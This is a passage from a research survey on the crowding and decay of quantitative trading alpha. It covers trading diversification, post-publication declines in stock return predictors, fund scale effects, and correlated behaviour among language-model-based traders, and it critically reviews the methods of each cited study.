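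Davis also compared the thirteen strategies with institutions' reported holdings. Davis defined systematic hedge funds as investment advisers with at least 500 stocks, a group that includes AQR, Renaissance and Two Sigma. On average, their portfolios resembled the published strategies more than other institutions' portfolios did, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that similarity to a published strategy doesn't reliably identify a statistical arbitrage fund. The comparison leaves out short positions, which make up a large part of many such funds' bets. The definition also includes some advisers that don't run such strategies and excludes some mutual funds that do.

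### When other funds' trades reduce costs

Funds with different strategies can help one another. Suppose a value fund wants to buy $10 million of each of two stocks, while a profitability fund wants to sell $6 million of the first and buy $6 million of the second. A $10 million order moves a stock's price by 1%, and everyone trades at the final price.

If impact is linear and the funds trade the first stock at the same time, their net purchase is $4 million and the price rises by 0.4%. The value fund loses $40,000 to price impact instead of $100,000. The profitability fund gains $24,000 because it sells at a higher price, instead of losing $36,000 by pushing the price down. Both funds buy the second stock, so its price rises by 1.6% and their combined cost goes up. The table shows the total costs for both stocks. For funds that trade at different times, the costs are calculated as if the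 impact of one fund's order disappears before the other trades.

| Price impact | Funds trade at different times | Funds trade at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $272,000 | $272,000 |
| Square root | $293,000 | $228,000 |

The saving on the first stock equals the extra cost on the second if price impact is proportional to order size. If impact instead grows with the square root of order size, the funds save 22% overall, because doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price.

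DeMiguel and colleagues call this *trading diversification*. In their theory, combining K strategies whose trades have a correlation of c multiplies the total cost by

[K(1 + (K − 1)c)]^((1 + g)/2) / K

where g is 1 for linear impact and ½ for square-root impact. With two strategies and linear impact, this is just 1 + c, so costs fall only if the trades tend to go in opposite directions. With square-root impact, two strategies save money as long as c is below about 0.26. Eighteen strategies with unrelated trades would cut the cost by about half.

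They then estimated the effect for 18 characteristics of US companies. The table shows some of their capacity estimates, where capacity is again the size at which price impact uses up the return.

| Characteristic | Capacity alone | Capacity when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profitability | $76.4 billion | $102.0 billion |
| Research spending relative to market value | $51.8 billion | $51.0 billion |
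| Book-to-market | $34.6 billion | $42.9 billion |
| Asset growth | $14.6 billion | $22.4 billion |
| All eighteen | $195.6 billion | $286.9 billion |

Total capacity rises by 47%, and the profit at the best size rises by 26%. In a later version, DeMiguel and colleagues report gains of 45% and 22%.

Through the same effect, competition among investors in one strategy can raise the profits of investors in another. DeMiguel, Martin-Utrera and Uppal (2019) titled a revised version of their paper *Can Competition Increase Profits in Factor Investing?* In their model, some investors trade on asset growth and others on gross profitability. When a single investor starts to trade on profitability, the asset-growth investors' profits rise by 85%. If twenty competing investors, who trade more in total, replace that one, the asset-growth investors' profits rise by another 25%.

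This corresponds to a negative r in the ten-fund formula. Two funds with an r of −0.5 would each keep a net alpha of 6/(2 − 0.5) = 4%, compared with 3% for a fund on its own. Their trades also correct less of the mispricing, because the price hardly moves when one fund buys what the other sells.

The capacity figures may overstate how much learning strategies help one another through offsetting trades. A fund that combines dozens of predictors nets its own trades before it sends an order, so if its rivals combine the same predictors in a similar way, they have little left to offset with one another. Funds that follow one simple rule have the same problem. *Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025) extends DeMiguel and colleagues' model over time and finds that crowding sped up after 2015. Less alpha remained than the model predicted, and the shortfall was related to the growth of exchange-traded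 funds that follow such rules.

### Language models as traders

Funds that use language models may be more alike, since many can rent the same few models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of eight language models whose stock-price predictions tended to move together. It also cites a prediction-market experiment in which ten forecasters built from language models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68, three times that of Davis's strategies. With a correlation that high, even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to no more than 1.5 independent ones.

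Ross, So and De Simone (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested the consequences in a simulated market. The leading language models behaved alike, and the similarity was stronger among more capable models. Adding more of them made the market less risky when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a source of risk when they all read the same misinformation. These results support distinguishing funds that are correct in the same way from funds that make the same mistakes, a distinction that Meng and Chen's formula blurs.

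Other experiments seem to point the other way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes work at the Federal Reserve in which language models copied others less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. But traders who ignore one another can still reach the same conclusion if they have learned from the same text. In another study that the survey covers, models did copy analysts' ratings when their instructions included them. A third study found that similar instructions led to similar trades, so funds that write their own instructions and supply their own data may differ more than the experiments suggest.

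Experiments on forecasts and simulated trades can't show how much real funds' orders overlap. Economists have a standard measure of herding, which checks whether more funds than expected trade a stock in the same direction, but the survey found no study that applied it to language models trading in live markets.

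## Whether alpha has fallen in real markets, and whether capital is the cause

Many trading rules earn less than they used to. The strategies that Da and colleagues simulated for individual US stocks earned little after 2005, and portfolios built on published predictors have lost about half of their return since the original studies. Competition from additional capital could explain both results, but returns can also fall for several other reasons, and researchers have rarely been able to measure how much money follows a given signal.

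### Five reasons for a falling return

Suppose a researcher finds that shares of companies with little debt returned 6% a year more than shares of companies with a lot of debt over thirty years. In the next fifteen years, the difference is only 3%. Traders may have read the research and bought the low-debt shares until they were no longer so cheap. The researcher may instead have tried many patterns and published the one with the luckiest record, in which case the true figure was never 6%. Low-debt companies may also have become safer, so investors stopped demanding extra return for holding their shares. Or trading may have become cheaper, which would let people who already knew the pattern trade on it more and shrink the difference.

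Finally, the fall may be due to chance. If the portfolio's volatility is 10% a year, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a fall of 3 points would not be unusual even if the true average had stayed the same.

| Explanation | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Capital | The fall starts when traders learn of the pattern, and their positions in the stocks grow |
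| Overfitting | The fall starts as soon as the original data end, and returns are also lower in older data and other countries |
| Changed risk | The portfolio becomes less volatile or loses less in recessions |
| Cheaper trading | Published and unpublished patterns weaken at the same time |
| Chance | Some patterns weaken and others strengthen, with little change in the average |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and cheaper trading lowers alpha partly by drawing in more capital. The ideal data would list the positions of everyone who trades on the signal. They would also include some inflows unrelated to past returns. Funds grow after they do well, so when a normal year follows a lucky one, growth appears to have reduced returns. Most researchers have had only returns and dates.

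### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used the delay between the end of a study's data and its publication to separate the effects of overfitting from those of trading. They collected 97 predictors of US stock returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks the original study expected to do best and sold the fifth it expected to do worst. They then compared returns over three periods: the original data (27 years on average), the gap between the end of those data and publication (almost five years), and the time from publication to 2013 (13 years).

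Overfitting inflates returns only in the data the researcher searched, so its effect should disappear after that sample ends. Most traders learn of the predictor later, when the paper is published.

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall since the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.58% | – |
| After the data end, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

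(The estimated falls compare each predictor with its own earlier record, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.)

McLean and Pontiff conclude that overfitting explains a loss of at most 26% of the original return, because part of that loss may come from traders who saw a draft before publication and started early. That leaves a further loss of at least 32% to be explained by trading by people who learned from the research. The average fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because the portfolios have an average correlation of only 0.033. By the formula in the previous section, 97 of them spread risk as well as about 23 uncorrelated ones.

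Returns fell later than the three averages suggest. In the first year after the original data end, they were as high as before, although any boost from overfitting should have disappeared at once. After publication, returns stayed at their pre-publication level for two years and then fell further in the third. Slow learning by traders could explain the delay after publication, but not the earlier one. But the estimates for single years are noisy.

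Lower trading costs are a poor explanation for the fall in returns after publication. Other researchers had found that twelve well-known patterns weakened after 1993, and credited hedge funds and lower trading costs. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared each of their predictors with the others in the same month, which removes any change that affected all of them equally. The fall was still 53%. A change in risk is also a poor explanation, because it would have to follow publication dates scattered over decades.

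They also found signs of the trading itself. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks that a predictor selects, and short sellers shifted towards those it predicts will do poorly. The predictor's returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of unpublished ones, as they would if the same funds had started to trade all the published ones.

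In another of their tests, predictors that select illiquid or volatile stocks earned more than those that select easily traded stocks, both before and after publication. This helps to explain why some mispricing survives, but not why mispricing shrank.

The remaining return is about 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, before trading costs. In the earlier example of a fund that replaces its whole portfolio every month, trading cost 6% a year. So a fund may not profit from a return that persists in the data, which is consistent with the view that capital drives net alpha to zero. The portfolios also give tiny companies as much weight as large ones, and the figures are average returns rather than alphas.

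This is the best evidence that trading lowers the returns on known patterns. But McLean and Pontiff did not measure how much capital traders committed, so we can't use their result to estimate how much further returns would fall if that capital doubled.

### How much alpha survives

*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) did measure alpha. It studied 153 predictors, used the market as the benchmark, and limited the influence of tiny companies. The average alpha in US stocks was 0.49% a month in the original data and 0.26% afterwards, a fall of 47%. Of the predictors that the original studies had found significant, 83% still had positive returns.

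Because of the winner's curse, some fall would have occurred even if nobody had searched for lucky patterns or traded on the results. Jensen and colleagues calculate how much of a measured alpha should survive:

1 / (1 + σ²/(Tτ²))

Here σ is the monthly volatility of a predictor's portfolio, T is the number of months in the original data, and τ measures how much true alphas differ between predictors. With values of 2.9%, 420 months and 0.41%, the result is about 0.9. Ordinary noise alone should therefore have reduced an alpha of 0.49% to about 0.44%, so it explains only a small part of the fall to 0.26%.

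Jensen and colleagues also compared predictors with one another. If 0.9 is right, a predictor whose alpha was 1 point higher in the original data should have an alpha about 0.9 points higher in other periods. The actual difference was 0.57 points in the years before the original data and 0.26 points in the years after. Nobody traded on a study decades before its publication, so its readers can't have caused the shortfall from 0.9 to 0.57. Their trading could have caused the further drop to 0.26. This separation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of predictors and markets have changed in other ways. Jensen and colleagues say only that the highest alphas "may be data-mined or arbitraged down".

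Evidence from other countries is mixed. Jensen and colleagues found alphas of similar size inside and outside the United States, which is hard to explain if the original results were chance patterns in US data. They cite Jacobs and Müller, who found that only the United States had a reliable fall in returns after publication. Capital could be the cause if traders mostly apply the research to US stocks. But overfitting could also explain the fall, because most of the original studies used US data and overfitting would inflate the earlier returns only there.

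*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) gives more weight to overfitting. For the investment firm Capital Fund Management, they rebuilt 72 strategies published before 2011. The strategies' Sharpe ratios fell by about half after the original data ended. A simple model of overfitting, with no arbitrage, had predicted a fall of almost exactly that size. In seven foreign markets that the original researchers apparently hadn't examined, the strategies had Sharpe ratios about 57% as high as the original US ones, after an adjustment for the smaller number of stocks.

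Rej and his co-authors then found that strategies lost more if they needed complicated formulas, or if their records depended on a few observations or on exactly which stocks were in the sample. Such complexity and sensitivity are both signs of overfitting. Strategies that traded large-company stocks, which are easier to arbitrage, also lost more. But ease of arbitrage added little to what the signs of overfitting already explained.

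This doesn't show that capital has a small effect, because company size is a poor measure of the money in a strategy, and a poor measure makes any cause look weaker than it is. Performance also fell more for newer strategies. Rej says this could mean either that more capital is now invested in each discovery or that researchers have used up the easy discoveries and now search harder. The size of the publication effect remains in dispute. Chen and Zimmermann corrected published results for bias and found that returns fell by only 12% after publication.

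### Fund size and industry size

Mutual funds report their assets, so researchers can compare their returns with capital directly. But skilled managers attract money, which can make large funds look good even if size hurts their returns. Comparing each fund with its own past removes lasting differences in skill but introduces another error. Suppose a fund can expect to beat its benchmark by 1% every year, whatever its size. One year it gets lucky and beats the benchmark by 9%. Investors double its assets, and the next year it beats the benchmark by the usual 1%. Because its excess return fell by 8 percentage points after it grew, growth appears to have hurt the fund even though size had no effect.

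Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, designed a method that avoids both errors. They measured each fund's return and size relative to its own later averages and predicted its size using only its earlier history, so a lucky return no longer biases the comparison. They applied the method to 3,126 US stock funds from 1979 to 2011.

Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues found that funds did worse as they grew, but the effect was not statistically significant. The size of the whole industry had a clearer effect. When active funds together managed more money, each fund did worse against its benchmark. This effect was stronger among funds that traded often, had volatile returns or bought small companies, where price impact should matter most. *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management* (2022), a later study they wrote with Min Zhu, used methods less sensitive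 to extreme values and found that both fund size and industry size reduced returns.

The model of competing funds predicts an effect of industry size if the funds' trades overlap. But the industry has only one size at any time, so Pástor and colleagues couldn't compare funds in the same month that faced different amounts of competing capital. Anything else that grew between 1979 and 2011, such as the money in hedge funds, might therefore be partly responsible for the apparent effect of mutual funds. McLean and Pontiff could make same-month comparisons because publication dates differ.

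Star ratings from the research firm Morningstar provide a better natural experiment for single funds. A tiny difference in past returns can earn a fund an extra star, and investors then send it much more money than an almost identical fund just below the threshold. Reuter and Zitzewitz, whose work Pástor and colleagues describe, found no evidence that the extra money lowered returns. The design is strong, but it tests the growth of one fund, not the combined growth of its rivals.

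Pástor and colleagues also argue that competition hid a large improvement in skill, which they define as the alpha a fund would earn on its first dollar if it had no rivals. By this measure, the average fund improved from 0.24% a month in 1979 to 0.42% in 2011, although actual performance showed no trend. The calculation adds back the returns that competition is estimated to have removed, so these figures depend on the estimated effect of industry size. A comparison by age gives more direct support. Funds up to three years old beat those more than ten years old by 0.9% a year before fees, which suggests that newer entrants were more skilled.

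The same thing could happen with machine-learning strategies. If their forecasts improve as more money follows them, the improvement can offset the alpha lost to capital and keep alpha level. Neither a steady return nor a falling one is therefore enough to show whether capital reduces alpha.

### Counting launches instead of capital

Banks and asset managers sell ready-made trading strategies to pension funds and other large investors, usually based on a backtest, a calculation of what the strategy would have earned in the past. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compared the backtests of 1,726 such strategies with their results after launch. The data cover ten institutions from 2009 to 2025 and came from Liu's employer, an asset manager.

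The average return was 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after, with every strategy scaled to a volatility of 10%. Liu couldn't see how much money investors had put into the strategies and instead used the number of similar strategies launched in the same year as a stand-in for crowding. That number ranged from 1 to 105, with a median of 10.

Liu found no direct effect of the number of launches on how far the average strategy's return fell, but the test could easily have missed one. By Liu's estimates, having 105 launches rather than 10 could have raised or lowered the return by about 2 points a year, which is large compared with the average fall of 3.1 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because strategies of one type launched in the same year share the same market conditions, and Liu calculated the standard errors as if they were independent. The number of launches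 is also an imperfect measure of crowding, because it doesn't account for how much money each strategy attracted.

Liu found that crowding mattered in the first six months, and suggests that it briefly used up the strategies' capacity. But the estimates seem to contradict that explanation, because good records carried over better in crowded years. In a year with 10 similar launches, a strategy that had returned 1 percentage point more than another before launch returned about 0.05 points more afterwards. In a year with 105 launches, it returned about 0.3 points more. New money could have caused this for a while by pushing up the prices of stocks the strategies already held, but the data don't show whether it did.

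The timing of launches seems more important. Strategies launched after their type had done unusually badly gained 0.8 points on average, while those launched after unusually good periods lost about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Sellers may simply launch what has recently done well, and returns then go back to normal with no help from arbitrage. (Liu also cites a regression in support of this, but its positive coefficient means that strategies launched after good periods lost less relative to similar ones.)

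### Reading crowding from a falling curve

*Not All Factors Crowd Equally*, by Chorok Lee, illustrates how easily a falling return becomes evidence of crowding. The first version proposes that alpha follows the curve

K / (1 + λt)

where K is the starting alpha, t is time and λ is the rate at which traders discover the signal. This is the earlier formula α/(N+1) with a number of funds that grows steadily over time. (The paper's derivation contains an algebra mistake, but correct algebra gives a curve of the same shape.)

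Lee fitted the curve to eight well-known US portfolios from 1995 to 2024. For momentum, it explained 65% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio, compared with 61% for an exponential curve and 51% for a straight line. In the first version of the paper, Lee treats this as support for the model of competing traders. But the difference between 65% and 61% is small, and the Sharpe ratios come from overlapping three-year windows. Only ten windows fit into the thirty years without overlapping. For six of the eight portfolios, the curve explained 15% or less of the variation.

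The first version's claim that crowding sped up after 2015 rests on momentum's average Sharpe ratio, which was 0.15 when the curve predicted 0.30. By this measure, any return below the prediction counts as crowding, whatever caused it. The evidence for a link to exchange-traded funds is a correlation of −0.63 between their trading volume and the accumulated shortfall. But the shortfall is a running total of mostly negative numbers, so it keeps falling, and trading in these funds grew over the same years. Two series with steady trends will be correlated even if they are unrelated.

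In a revised version, Lee accepts that falling returns don't prove crowding, and reports tests that show why. For all eight portfolios, the fitted curve predicted later Sharpe ratios less accurately than assuming the latest value would continue. Lee also simulated returns in markets without crowding, and crashes were still more frequent in months that the measure classed as crowded, by 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points on average.

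A crash lowers the Sharpe ratio, which increases the shortfall, so the measure labels the month of the crash as crowded. In the first version, crashes in one portfolio that buys recent losers were 7.7 points more common when it was crowded, and this effect could explain much of that difference.

Meng and Chen's half-life formula has a similar weakness, since it attributes all decay beyond an assumed natural rate to AI. Lou and Polk avoided the problem by first measuring crowding from how closely stocks moved together, then looking at what those stocks earned.

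### A learning strategy refitted every week

The predictors in the publication studies were fixed rules, but the returns of a strategy that keeps refitting its model might hold up better. *Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) tested this with TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on many kinds of time series. Anyone can download such a model and adapt it to market data, so many traders could end up with related forecasts.

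Zhang used second-by-second quotes for 503 large and 1,947 smaller US companies, along with cryptocurrency prices, from January 2023 to January 2025. Every week, Zhang refitted the first version of TimesFM on the most recent twelve months of data. The strategy bought when the model's forecast was above the current price and sold when it was below.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025 despite the refitting. Zhang's estimate of the highest Sharpe ratio that any strategy built on the model could have achieved also fell steadily over this period, and the gap between the two widened. Neither changed abruptly when Google released the first version of TimesFM or its successor.

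In a separate test over the whole period, the best achievable Sharpe ratio was 3.87 for the second version of TimesFM, 2.41 to 3.39 for four other pretrained models, and 1.73 to 3.44 for five ordinary neural networks, so pretraining gave no consistent advantage. These figures and the upper limit in the weekly test are estimates, and they depend on a questionable formula that subtracts the risk from the shared model, even though Zhang treats that risk as the part investors should be paid for. The fall in the strategy's own Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on this formula.

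Zhang attributes the decline to the market gradually absorbing the models' signals as more traders adopted them and competitors used them better. The refitting makes it less likely that the strategy failed because its settings were out of date. But the decline began before the first release, when outsiders couldn't yet have traded on that model. Other traders may have had similar forecasts from other models, or may have become faster. Calmer markets could also have reduced the profits. A Sharpe ratio measured over a single year has a standard error of about 1, so luck could account for a noticeable fall.

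The data begin in January 2023, so the weekly fits in that year can't have used a full twelve months of data. The early part of the decline may therefore partly reflect a change in how much data the model had.

The lack of a break at the release dates is weak evidence against capital as the cause. A release resembles the publication of a paper, and the returns that McLean and Pontiff studied took more than two years after publication to fall further, but Zhang's data end soon after the release of the second version. Traders may react faster to a model they can download than to a journal article, but the test did not measure how many traders used the model or how much money they traded with it.

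The strategy also trades at intervals of one second. In a related test on cryptocurrencies, the model's forecasts were most strongly linked to returns at a tenth of a second, and the link faded within a few price updates. A fund can put little money into such brief opportunities, and faster rivals can take them. The decline is therefore weak evidence about strategies that hold stocks for months, where most of the capital could go.

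A convincing test for those strategies would track investment flows as well as returns. Morningstar's ratings suggest one way to do this. If a rating sent new money to some funds that use machine-learning strategies but not to nearly identical funds, researchers could check whether the stocks favored by the funds that received the money became less profitable for everyone who held them. Researchers would need to know which funds trade on such models, and a mention of AI in a fund's filings isn't enough to show that.
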